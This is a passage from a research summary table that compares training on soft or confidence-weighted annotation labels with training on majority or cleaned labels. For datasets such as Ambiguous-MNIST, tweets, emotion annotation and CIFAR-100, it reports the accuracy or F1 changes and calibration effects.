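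| Pavlovic and colleagues, disputed Ambiguous-MNIST images | About 6 yes/no/unsure answers | Cleaned labels | +4.4 to +6.3 | KL 0.91 → 0.48 (LeNet) |
| Wu and colleagues, tweets | Confidence and second choices | Confidence-weighted votes | +1.4 (F1) | ECE 0.198 → 0.106 |
| Wu and colleagues, debunks | Confidence | Confidence-weighted votes | +2.1 (F1) | ECE 0.190 → 0.096 |
| *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* | Votes on social media posts | Majority votes | No significant change on disputed posts | – |
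| *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* | Vote shares per emotion | "Any annotator" labels | Lower F1 | Closer to vote shares |
| Khorasani and colleagues, synthetic images | Class probabilities from normalizing flows | Most likely class | Up to about +1 | No comparison |
| Morad and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Bayesian teacher | Original labels | +3.7 to +6.3 | Not measured |
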